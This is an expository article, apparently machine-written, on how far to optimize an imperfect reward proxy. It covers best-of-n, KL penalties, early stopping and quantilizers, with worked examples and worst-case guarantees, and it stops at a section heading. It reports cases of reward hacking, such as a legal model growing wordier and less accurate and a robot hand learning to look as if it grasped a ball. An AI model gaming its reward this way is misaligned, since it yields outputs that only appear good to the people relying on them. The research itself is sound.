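# How Far to Optimize an Imperfect Objective: Choosing Conservatism Settings When True Value Cannot Be Observed

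## The setting a developer has to choose, and why tuning alone does not settle it

Overoptimization is the loss of real quality that occurs when an AI system pursues a measurable score too hard. Developers use such scores to train and run AI systems because what they want, such as a helpful answer or a safe action, is hard and sometimes impossible to measure. Overoptimization is an instance of Goodhart's law, an adage from monetary economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

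Developers respond by limiting how far the optimization goes, for example by stopping training early or penalizing the system for moving away from a model they already trust. Any such limit depends on a number that someone has to choose. If the number is too cautious, the system misses improvements that the score could have delivered, and if it is too loose, the score keeps rising while the outputs get worse. The right number between these two errors depends on the real quality of the outputs, which the developer cannot measure.

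### Proxy, true value and reference policy

Suppose a chatbot has to answer the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The developer wants a correct and helpful answer, and an answer's true value is how well it meets that goal. Paying people to judge every candidate answer would cost too much, so the developer collects a limited number of human comparisons between pairs of answers and trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model's score is the proxy for true value. Training the chatbot to raise this score is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The chatbot before this training is the reference policy, where a "policy" is a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs.

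Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave this riddle to a 1.2-billion-parameter language model. They used best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one that a proxy, here a small reward model, scores highest. A single draw produced a rambling answer about mussels. The best of ten was "A sponge", which is correct. It scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on a much larger reward model used as a stand-in for true value. The best of a hundred was a sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the stand-in. The stand-in score then recovered, and the best of 30,000, about a pothole, scored 0.95 on the proxy and 0.55 on the stand-in. Scores on single questions are noisy in this way, and a smooth decline appears only in averages over many questions.

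Reward models acquire errors in ordinary ways. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert says the reward model's score is at best correlated with a chatbot's performance. Lambert distinguishes the resulting problem, overoptimization, from overfitting, in which a model improves on its training data but not elsewhere. Testing on new prompts will usually expose overfitting, but it won't expose overoptimization as long as the same reward model scores the answers.

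*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with a numerical example. A prompt has three possible outputs. Two are common, each with probability 0.49 under the reference policy, and their true values are 0.9 and 0.6. The third has probability 0.02 and a true value of 0.4, but it has a feature that the reward model overrates. The proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, respectively, so the worst output gets the highest score. A developer who checked the proxy only on the two common outputs would miss this error, because the proxy ranks those two correctly. Applying best-of-n to these numbers gives the following averages.

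| Draws (n) | Average proxy | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 10 | 0.624 | 0.808 |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 |

The proxy rises in every row, but true value peaks at four draws and by a hundred has fallen far below what the reference policy achieves without optimization.

### The four settings

In reinforcement learning, the developer samples answers from the current model, scores them with the proxy, adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, and repeats. The simplest conservatism setting is the number of rounds to run before stopping. In practice, the developer saves a copy of the model at intervals and releases one of the copies.

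A developer can also build the restraint into the objective. In the form given by Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, training maximizes

average proxy − β × KL(new policy ‖ reference policy),

where KL is a measure of distance defined below and β is the KL coefficient. The best policy under this objective has a simple form: it multiplies the reference probability of each output by e^(r/β), where r is the output's proxy score, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. An output that scores one point higher than another gains on it by a factor of e^(1/β). With a large β that factor is close to 1 and little changes; with a very small β nearly all the probability flows to the top score. The number means nothing apart from the units of the proxy, since a developer who doubled every score would have to double β to get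 the same policy back. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives the alternative of fixing a cap on KL and maximizing the proxy beneath it. The solution has the same exponential form, so a penalty and a budget lead to the same family of policies.

Best-of-n needs no training. The developer's setting is n, the number of outputs to draw from the reference policy. The developer scores them all and releases the one with the highest score.

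A less familiar option is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed in a paper announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). The concern was that a system told to make money on the stock market might not care whether it caused a crash. A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's outputs by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q and picks among those at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 0.1, it could draw 1,000 outputs, keep the best 100 and release one of those at random. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that at q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the reference policy, and as q approaches 0 it chooses the highest-scoring output that policy could produce. For values in between, no output becomes more than 1/q times as probable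 as it was under the reference policy. If ordinary traders almost never take the action that crashes the market, a 0.1-quantilizer built on their behavior takes it at most ten times as often as they do.

### Distance from the reference policy

Comparing a β with an n or a q requires a common measure of how far the new policy has moved. The usual measures are all based on the ratio of an output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy.

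KL divergence is the average of the natural logarithm of that ratio, taken over outputs of the new policy. It is measured in nats and is zero when the two policies are identical. A quantilizer makes every output it can produce 1/q times as probable, so its KL divergence is ln(1/q), though ties at the cutoff complicate this slightly. For best-of-n, the calculation uses each output's percentile u in the proxy ranking. The highest of n random percentiles has density n·u^(n−1), and the KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density, which is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

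Beirami and colleagues proved that the best-of-n formula for KL is an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, so the true KL cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69, however large n is, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when each output is so improbable that n draws seldom repeat one, which is true for long answers and moderate n but not for yes-or-no questions.

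Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself over the new policy's outputs and subtracts 1, which is equivalent to averaging the squared ratio over the reference policy's outputs and subtracting 1. The maximum probability ratio is the largest ratio for any output. These measures can differ greatly for the same policy. If a policy moves 1% of its probability onto an output that the reference policy would produce once in a million draws, the KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100 and the maximum ratio is 10,000.

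The table below gives the figures for n = 10 and q = 0.1, with a matching quantilizer and a matching KL penalty for comparison. The last column assumes that the proxy is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference policy.

| Setting | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Maximum ratio | Average proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, n = 10 | 1.40 | 4.26 | 10 | 0.91 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 2.30 | 9.00 | 10 | 0.95 |
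| Quantilizer, q = 0.246 | 1.40 | 3.07 | 4.1 | 0.88 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.09 | 1.41 | 4.56 | 11.1 | 0.91 |

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post on the mathematics of best-of-n, describes the method as roughly taking the top 1/n of the distribution. That is right by the maximum ratio, which is 10 for both best-of-10 and a 0.1-quantilizer. But the 0.1-quantilizer has a considerably higher KL divergence, and the quantilizer that matches best-of-10 on KL samples from about the top quarter.

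Which measure a developer should use depends on what is known about the proxy. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study the case where only the proxy's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's outputs is known. Their results depend on the average probability ratio, which equals 1 plus chi-squared. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the new policy's outputs is at most the reference error times the square root of this ratio. With a reference error of 0.1, the average error could be as high as 0.23 for best-of-10 and 0.32 for a 0.1-quantilizer. Huang and colleagues also proved that, for policies with a given average ratio, no selection method can avoid losses of this order in every case.

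No formula gives the KL distance for a stopping point. A developer can estimate it by sampling from a saved copy of the model and averaging the log ratios of the probabilities that the copy and the starting model assign to each sample. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling the length of a run would about quadruple the distance.

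### The rise-and-fall curve

The standard evidence that true value first rises and then falls comes from the same work by Gao and colleagues. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They called it the gold model and defined true value as its score. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They held back a tenth of these labels for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score throughout.

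Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the average gold score, measured from the reference policy's average, with

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d).

Here α and β are fitted constants that differ between the methods, and this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

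The curves peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The best-of-n curve is fairly flat around its peak, so a developer who overshoots the best d by a third loses only a ninth of the attainable gain, although the corresponding increase in n can be enormous. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be near n = 1,400, and overshooting d by a third would raise n to about 180,000. Rough tuning would therefore be enough if the fitted curve captured everything that mattered.

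Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score, which might otherwise level off, mainly to optimization moving the outputs away from the kind the reward model was trained on. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model will keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. If the proxy were just the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would not fall, because each extra point of proxy would add a fixed fraction of a point of true value. That fraction would be half if the noise varied as much as the true value did.

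Gao and colleagues also varied the KL coefficient in the reinforcement-learning runs. The gold score depended only on the policy's KL distance from its starting point, not on the coefficient. A penalty made the run settle at an earlier point on the same curve, which they call "akin to early stopping". Lambert, however, writes in his textbook chapter that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance. Gao and colleagues measured no such benefit, but they tested only one environment and warned that their result might be sensitive to other training choices.

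The same KL can also reflect different amounts of optimization under different methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same score. OpenAI's post reports that in summarization and similar tasks, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a decline at a much lower logged KL in a model trained with reinforcement learning to answer legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 0.50 to 0.33. The logged KL at step 45 was 0.007. The log may record an average per token rather than per answer, which would explain part of the gap, but a developer who treated 10 nats as a safe budget would have had no warning. By the end of training, the model cited more sources and wrote longer answers in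 more lawyerly language. On a larger set of 320 questions, it got 141 wrong that it had once answered correctly, and only 4 had changed from wrong to right.

Optimizing an imperfect proxy harder does not always make true value rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the trivial case of a proxy that is too high by the same amount everywhere. This proxy still ranks all outputs correctly, so best-of-n does no harm at any n. The paper also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true value, depending on the conditions, may improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A developer therefore cannot assume that a peak exists, or that it lies where someone else found one.

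### Without a gold model

In all these experiments, the researchers had a standard to check their results against. Gao and colleagues had the gold model. Huang and colleagues found that best-of-n first raised and then lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems with known solutions. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter model and chose the best n by comparing gold scores for values up to 8,192. They also tied the sensible KL budget to the amount of preference data. But they describe the gold reward in the alignment problem as "never observed".

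In deployment, the developer has no gold model. They can see the proxy, compute the KL divergence, and set all four numbers, but they can't see the gold model's curve, which would show them which values are good. Developers do tune against better measurements, such as careful human ratings of a few thousand outputs, and it helps. Lambert describes a cheaper version in which researchers split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimized against one, and tracked scores from the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second.

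However, such a check catches only errors that the two measurements do not share. Two reward models trained on halves of the same dataset will both learn the raters' mistakes. Human ratings have a similar weakness, since raters sometimes choose the option that only appears to match their intent. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball, and they name this gap between labels and intent as the main limitation of their study. A single quality score can also hide a particular harm. *CriticHack* (2026), on robots trained against visual reward models, reports that task success rose while a specific failure of understanding became more common, so a developer who tuned to the success rate would have kept optimizing.

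Tuning replaces the original proxy with a better one but does not settle how far to trust the better one. The developer therefore has to choose a setting under uncertainty, weighing outcomes that they cannot distinguish with any available measurement.

### A running example

A simple model illustrates the disagreement about how to make that decision. Suppose the proxy score is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, so imitating that policy gives an average score of 0.5. A q-quantilizer samples evenly from scores between 1 − q and 1, so its average score is 1 − q/2, which is 0.95 at q = 0.1 and 0.995 at q = 0.01.

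True value is the proxy minus the harm that the proxy leaves out. Carey sets up the problem in much the same way, splitting performance into an explicit reward and an unknown implicit one, and assuming that people's demonstrations lose at most k on average from the implicit part. In the running example, the reference policy's hidden harm averages exactly k, no output has a negative harm, and nobody knows which outputs are harmful. If k = 0.02, every output could do a harm of 0.02, or one output in a thousand could do a harm of 20 and the rest none. In the second case, a developer who inspected a hundred of the reference policy's outputs would find no harmful ones about nine times in ten.

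The best q depends on where the harmful outputs fall in the proxy ranking. If they are spread evenly, a quantilizer's average cost is 0.02 at any setting, and the developer should make q as low as possible. If they all have low proxy scores, optimization removes them, and a low q gives even higher true value. If the one harmful output in a thousand is at the very top of the ranking, it makes up one output in a hundred at q = 0.1. The average cost is then 0.2 and true value is 0.75, still well above the 0.48 that imitation gives. At q = 0.01 it makes up one in ten, the average cost is 2, and true value is about −1. The proxy scores and k are the same in all these cases.

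The proposed rules for choosing a setting fall into three families. Under a worst-case rule, the developer assumes the proxy is wrong wherever that would do the most damage and picks the setting whose lowest possible true value is highest. Under a Bayesian rule, the developer assigns probabilities to where the proxy might be wrong and picks the setting with the highest average true value. Rules such as minimax regret fall between these two. Under a satisficing rule, the developer decides what level of true value is good enough and looks for a setting that reaches it, preferably one that would still reach it if the proxy were badly wrong.

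## Choosing for the worst case

Decision theorists call the worst-case rule maximin because it maximizes the minimum. Abraham Wald established it in statistics in the 1940s, when he treated a decision under uncertainty as a game against an opponent who chooses the state of the world. He worked with losses and minimized the largest one, so the rule is often called minimax. He thought it reasonable when the decision maker has no prior probabilities. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, places maximin at one end of a family of rules that rank actions by a chosen quantile of their possible outcomes. Maximin ranks them by the lowest quantile, and its optimistic opposite, maximax, by the highest.

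### The case for assuming the worst

To average over the ways a reward model might be wrong, a developer has to assign a probability to each, including errors that nobody has noticed. Past frequencies help little, because developers correct the errors they find, and the rest are ones that no check has caught. In the running example with k = 0.02, suppose the hidden harm is either spread evenly or concentrated in the top 0.1% of outputs by proxy score. One engineer gives the concentrated case a probability of one in two, and another gives it one in ten thousand. For a quantilizer with q = 0.01, the first engineer expects a true value of about zero and the second expects 0.97, and neither has data that would change the other's estimate. To apply maximin, they only need to agree that the concentrated case is possible.

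It is more reasonable to be pessimistic about where a proxy's errors lie than about the weather. Maximin has a reputation for paranoia because risks usually don't depend on the decision being made, just as hail is no more likely to fall on a field because the farmer hasn't insured it. But optimization seeks out high scores, including those inflated by error. The harder the search, the more of the options it finds may owe their rank to error.

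The rule also suits decisions in which a bad outcome does much more harm than a missed improvement. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this trade-off in fields such as medicine and robotics. A doctor who ignored every uncertain prediction would be safe but useless, and one who always maximized expected benefit would accept a significant probability of poor outcomes. A worst-case rule is one way to choose a point between these extremes.

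In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue more generally for some limit. A humanoid robot run by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximized a randomly chosen reward function would rearrange the world to suit that function. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold between these two levels. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a fixed proxy for outcomes ends up below the threshold unless the proxy carries an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. They also prove that restricting the agent's capabilities by the right amount averts the catastrophe and produces something valuable. Their results concern averages over a prior, so a Bayesian who accepted the conditions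 would also have reason for caution. But the results support having a limit more than they support any particular one, and the developer still faces the difficulty of finding the right amount of restriction.

Maximin alone cannot choose a conservatism setting. If the hidden harm could be anything, every setting has the same worst case, and the rule gives no reason to prefer one to another. The developer has to state some bound on how wrong the proxy can be, and that bound largely determines which setting maximin selects.

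### The quantilizer guarantee

Taylor's bound is the average hidden harm k of the reference policy. Write P(x) for the probability of output x under that policy and c(x) for the harm that the proxy misses. No output has a negative harm, and the average, the sum of P(x)·c(x) over all outputs, is k. A q-quantilizer produces each output with a probability Q(x) of at most P(x)/q. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up gives

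average harm = Σ Q(x)·c(x) ≤ Σ P(x)·c(x)/q = k/q,

and therefore

average true value ≥ average proxy − k/q.

The developer doesn't need to know which outputs are harmful, or how bad the worst of them is.

Taylor also proved that no other kind of policy has a better guarantee under these assumptions. Let t be a policy's maximum probability ratio, the largest factor by which it raises the probability of any output relative to the reference policy. In the worst case, all the hidden harm is on the output with that ratio. The reference policy's average harm is still k, but the new policy's is t·k, so its guarantee is its average proxy minus t·k. Among policies with a maximum ratio of t, the quantilizer with q = 1/t has the highest average proxy, because it raises the probability of the best-scoring outputs by the full factor t, working down the ranking until the probabilities sum to one, and gives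 all other outputs zero probability.

By the same reasoning, a policy that produces something the reference policy never does has no guarantee, because the opponent can make that output as harmful as they like without changing k. Carey points out that this is a problem for a natural compromise between imitation and optimization, in which a system picks the single output with the best weighted sum of proxy score and resemblance to human behavior. When the possible outputs form a continuum, each one has probability zero under the reference policy, so a system that always picks one could lose an unlimited amount. The KL penalty avoids this problem in the running example because its best policy spreads probability over many outputs.

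### Solving the running example

A q-quantilizer in the running example has an average proxy score of 1 − q/2, so its guarantee is 1 − q/2 − k/q. Lowering q raises the first part and worsens the last. Setting the derivative, −1/2 + k/q², to zero gives

q = √(2k), with a guarantee of 1 − √(2k).

If k = 0.005, the developer should sample from the top tenth and is guaranteed an average true value of 0.9. If k = 0.08, the developer should sample from the top 40%, and the guarantee falls to 0.6. The hidden harm is sixteen times as large in the second case, but q is only four times as large because it grows with the square root of k. When k reaches 0.5, q reaches 1 and the best policy is imitation.

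The worst case that sets these numbers is an ordinary failure in which a reward model stops tracking quality near the top of its range. Suppose k = 0.005 and the proxy is exactly right up to a score of 0.9, but every output scoring higher is really worth 0.9. The hidden harm of an output scoring u is then u − 0.9 above the threshold and zero below it, which averages 0.005 over the reference policy. No output is worth more than 0.9, so no policy can guarantee more than 0.9, and the 0.1-quantilizer guarantees exactly that. A developer can find this case worth guarding against without believing in hidden catastrophes.

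This argument also works when the proxy's scores are not evenly spread. The developer samples outputs from the reference policy and finds the threshold that their scores exceed by k on average, counting the excess as zero for scores below it. Keeping only the outputs above this threshold gives the best quantilizer, and its guaranteed value equals the threshold. If k is too large for any threshold within the range of scores to meet this condition, the developer imitates the reference policy.

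Developers who use best-of-n or a KL penalty can apply the worst-case rule too. In the running example, best-of-n has an average proxy of n/(n + 1) and a maximum ratio of n, so its guarantee is n/(n + 1) − nk. The best values are as follows.

| Method | k = 0.005 | k = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Best quantilizer | 0.90 (q = 0.1) | 0.60 (q = 0.4) |
| Best-of-n | 0.86 (n = 13) | 0.51 (n = 3) |
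| KL penalty | 0.86 (β = 0.07) | 0.47 (β = 0.45) |

The quantilizer has the best guarantee, as Taylor's result implies, but the margin is slight at the smaller k, so a developer with a working best-of-n system would lose little by keeping it. The developer would lose more by setting n or β out of habit. At k = 0.08, for example, best-of-13 has a guarantee of about −0.11, far worse than imitation.

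All these guarantees concern averages. With k = 0.02, the best q is 0.2 and the guarantee is 0.8. But if all the harm comes from one output in a thousand, which does a harm of 20, the quantilizer may still produce it once in 200 draws. The bound also covers only one decision at a time, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

### When the proxy underrates some outputs

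The derivation assumed that hidden harm is never negative, so no output's true value exceeds its proxy score. Carey examined what happens without this assumption if the implicit reward (true value minus proxy) still averages at least −k under the reference policy.

Suppose the implicit reward can be positive but has an upper limit c. The guarantee becomes

average true value ≥ average proxy − k/q − c(1 − q)/q,

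and a quantilizer still has the best guarantee available. The extra term can be large. In the running example the best q is now √(2(k + c)). With k = 0.005, admitting that an output might be as much as 0.075 better than its score moves the best q from 0.1 to 0.4. The reason is that unseen benefits can hide unseen harms. A reference policy with an average net loss of 0.005 might be doing nearly 0.08 of harm, offset by 0.075 of good that the proxy also fails to register. An optimized policy could keep the harm, multiply it, and lose the good.

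Carey proves that if the implicit reward has no upper limit, only imitating the reference policy carries any guarantee. Any other policy must produce some output more often than the reference policy does and another less often. An opponent can assign an enormous harm to the first output and an enormous benefit to the second, in proportions that leave the reference policy's average unchanged. The other policy's expected loss can then be as large as the opponent likes.

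In Carey's other case, the implicit reward has a lower limit but no upper one, so no single output can do more than a fixed amount b of hidden harm. The best guarantee then comes from either maximization or imitation, never from a quantilizer in between. Maximization guarantees the top proxy score minus b, and imitation guarantees the reference policy's average score minus k. In the running example with k = 0.005, maximization has the better guarantee if b is below about 0.505, and imitation does if b is above it. A worst-case rule can therefore favor maximization when harm is capped, even under Taylor's original assumption that no output is better than its score. For example, if k = 0.005 and no output can do more than 0.05 of hidden harm, maximization guarantees 0.95, while the 0.1-quantilizer guarantees 0.9.

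The task determines which of these cases applies. A proxy that measures money earned and omits damage to others may well overrate nearly everything, as Taylor's assumption requires. A reward model trained on human comparisons overrates some actions and underrates others, so a developer using one would need some estimate of c as well as k. MIRI also warns that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, because the average can be modest even when individual gains and losses are large.

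A small maximum ratio also gives little protection when the proxy is badly wrong about common outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* includes a numerical example in which the proxy's largest error, 0.9, falls on an output the starting policy already produces often. The starting policy had a true reward of about 0.31. Best-of-n lowered true reward from the outset, and even a deliberately restricted family of policies fell to a true reward of 0.04 while scoring 0.87 on the proxy. Such a proxy has a large k, so a developer who knew k would stay close to imitation. But a developer who assumed that familiar behavior was safe would set k too low, and the guarantee would not hold.

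### Carey's three environments

Carey tested quantilizers on three modified games, each with a proxy that an agent could exploit. In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley, and true value falls by one point for every time step it takes. The proxy rewards the car's rightward displacement at each step, so an agent can do well by staying on the right-hand hill without reaching the finish line. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot should stay up and move forward, but the proxy rewards average forward lean. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's own score, which a player can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table indefinitely. True value is that score minus a penalty for time spent doing this.

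The reference policy in each case was human play, recorded in 901 games of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. Carey ranked the recordings by proxy score, kept a top fraction, from a half to a hundredth, and trained a neural network to imitate only those. Carey compared the resulting networks with one that imitated all the recordings and with a reinforcement-learning agent that maximized the proxy.

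The maximizing agents all exploited the proxy and ended with low true value, and the quantilizers beat them in all three games. In Hopper, only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better than plain imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey's abstract describes quantilization as outperforming the baselines, which is true for the maximizers but not for the imitators.

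The pattern is also the opposite of what the theory would suggest. Only Video Pinball meets the condition for the guarantee, because its hidden harm can never be negative, yet the method did best in Hopper. This doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns an exact quantilizer. Carey used networks trained on samples, and names both the sampling and the imperfect imitation as sources of error. The small datasets probably mattered as well, since the top hundredth of 380 pinball games is about four games. In Video Pinball, lowering q did not clearly raise the proxy, so those networks were hardly quantilizers in the intended sense. The experiments do test whether a developer can obtain the guarantee by training on a filtered set of demonstrations, and imitation was the better choice in two of the three games.

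### Stopping by angle

Quantilization limits how probable any output can become. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) applies worst-case reasoning to when to stop training, using a different bound on the proxy's error.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a space of many dimensions. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, so it defines a direction in the same space, and a policy's average reward depends on how far its point lies in that direction. The angle θ between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two disagree. If θ is zero, they rank all policies identically. If θ is below 90 degrees, moving straight along the proxy's direction also raises the true reward.

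Training cannot move straight along the proxy's direction for long, because the possible policies form a bounded region with flat faces. When a run reaches a face, it has to slide along it, still gaining proxy reward but less for each unit of movement. Each further face turns the run more, and eventually it may overoptimize by moving in a direction that still raises the proxy slightly but lowers the true reward.

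The developer does not know the true direction, only that it lies within θ of the proxy's. Suppose the run is moving at an angle φ from the proxy's direction. In the worst case, the true direction is tilted the other way, and the angle between it and the movement is φ + θ. The true reward still rises in that case as long as φ + θ is below 90 degrees. The proxy gain per unit of movement equals its maximum possible rate times cos φ, and φ + θ passes 90 degrees exactly when cos φ falls below sin θ. So the rule is to stop as soon as

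proxy gain ÷ amount of behavioral change < sin θ × the maximum rate.

At 30 degrees, the developer stops when the rate of gain has fallen to half its maximum. At 10 degrees, training can continue until the rate falls to 17% of its maximum, and at 60 degrees it must stop at 87%. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the rate of gain keeps declining during training, as they expect it roughly will, this stopping point has the highest worst-case true reward of any point in the run. (The paper's pseudocode reverses the inequality and would continue training exactly when it should stop, but the corollary in the text is correct.) They also give a version that uses a penalty instead of a stopping point, with tan θ setting how heavily to penalize movement perpendicular to the proxy's direction.

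The researchers tested the rule on generated grids, random environments and branching trees. The largest random environments had 512 states. For each environment, they drew a true reward at random and made a series of proxies by mixing it with a second random reward in different proportions, which gave 30,400 data points. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule, but never fell when the rule was used.

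The protection from stopping early meant losing between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. Karwowski and colleagues call this loss "somewhat surprising". It tended to be smaller when the angle was small.

### Whether the price is too high

A developer could fairly object that true reward never fell in four out of five experiments, and that in those the rule could only do harm. Karwowski and colleagues' analysis strengthens the objection. They write that when the rule ends training, continuing would almost surely lower the reward for exactly one of the candidate true rewards and raise it for most of the others, so the developer gives up those gains to avoid a single loss.

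The running example has the same trade-off. If the hidden harm is spread evenly across outputs and k = 0.08, maximization has a true value of 0.92 and the worst-case quantilizer only 0.72, so the developer gives up more than a fifth of the attainable value for protection that wasn't needed. At k = 0.005 the loss is about a twentieth. Planning for the worst case therefore loses more value when the proxy isn't known to be good, which is also when the developer has the most reason to do it.

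Karwowski and colleagues accept that their methods can yield less true reward than unrestrained optimization. They say the methods are most applicable "when it is essential to avoid Goodharting", their name for the fall in true reward, and hope others will find relaxations that perform better in practice. They also suggest a less wasteful use of the same calculation. When the rate of gain crosses the threshold, a developer could take this as a sign that the proxy is no longer enough to decide how to change the policy, collect more information about the true reward, and continue the run instead of ending it.

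That answer is reasonable, but the objection still applies to ordinary uses. We cannot determine from the experiments how often guarding against the worst case is worth the reward it gives up. The 19.3% figure counts falls of any size, so a run that lost 1% of its reward counts as much as one whose reward collapsed. The proxies also came from random mixing, and a reward model's errors are not random in that way. Someone who thinks the worst case is unlikely will want to weigh it by its probability, and someone who minds the forgone reward may prefer minimax regret, which counts missed gains as losses.

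The guarantee also depends on the bound being true. Karwowski and colleagues warn that if the real angle is larger than the θ the developer supplied, the result may in the worst case be as bad as with no rule at all. They could calculate the angle because they had generated both rewards, but a developer has to estimate it, perhaps from expert judgments.

### Narrowing the worst case

One way to lower the price is to rule out more of the bad possibilities. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the true reward has a known correlation r with the proxy across the reference policy's behavior, and train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that fits. Correlation is the cosine of an angle, so this is close to Karwowski and colleagues' assumption, but here each action counts in proportion to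 how often the reference policy takes it. Let z be the new policy's average proxy score, in standard deviations above the reference policy's average. Measured in standard deviations of true reward, the guaranteed improvement over the reference policy is

r·z − √(1 − r²) × √(chi-squared divergence − z²).

Applied to the running example, the formula gives these guaranteed improvements.

| Policy | r = 0.3 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
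|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Best-of-3 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Best-of-5 | −0.29 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Best-of-10 | −1.01 | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | −1.98 | −0.74 | 0.29 |

Best-of-2 improves on imitation for any positive correlation, because its penalty term is zero in this example. The quantilizer no longer has an advantage. At r = 0.7, no quantilizer guarantees more than about 0.27, while best-of-3 guarantees 0.45. Which method is optimal in the worst case depends on the assumption made about hidden harm. Taylor's assumption allows a single rare output to account for all of it, so the largest probability ratio is what matters, and a quantilizer uses the full ratio it is permitted. A fixed correlation and standard deviation limit how much harm a rare output can account for, so a policy that shifts probability gradually toward higher scores does better.

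Liu and colleagues built on *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which had derived a looser lower bound from the same kind of correlation. *Correlated Proxies* also gives an example where its bound is too cautious. In that example, some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward, but no policy raises the bound above zero. A developer who followed the bound would stay with the reference policy, avoiding harm but missing the improvement.

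Liu and colleagues trained their method for the worst case, and it had better worst-case returns than the earlier method in tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring, a tomato-watering game and a language model. Its average true reward stayed competitive. In the traffic and pandemic environments, they also drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations, and their method had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. At least in these environments, planning for the worst did not require the sacrifice in ordinary performance that Karwowski and colleagues found.

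They still acknowledge that over-conservatism is a natural concern, and they offer a variant that excludes implausible worst cases by considering only true rewards built from a known list of features, such as commute time and acceleration in traffic. But the variant's performance declined when the true reward depended on features missing from the list, while the general version's performance fell only slightly.

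The ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the reference policy's is also hard to estimate in practice where the reference has little data. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with the earlier method still visited situations the reference policy never reached, because the network estimating this ratio had received too little training. A worst-case bound provides no guarantee in those situations. Training the network more thoroughly reduced these visits substantially.

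Developers still have to judge what correlation r to assume, and Liu and colleagues write that no principled method exists for choosing it. They tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for traffic, 0.4 for the language model and 0.9 for glucose monitoring. In the running example, raising r from 0.3 to 0.9 changes the best n from 2 to 5. A developer who chose 5 when the correlation was really 0.3 could do worse than by not optimizing at all.

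## Choosing by the average over what true value might be

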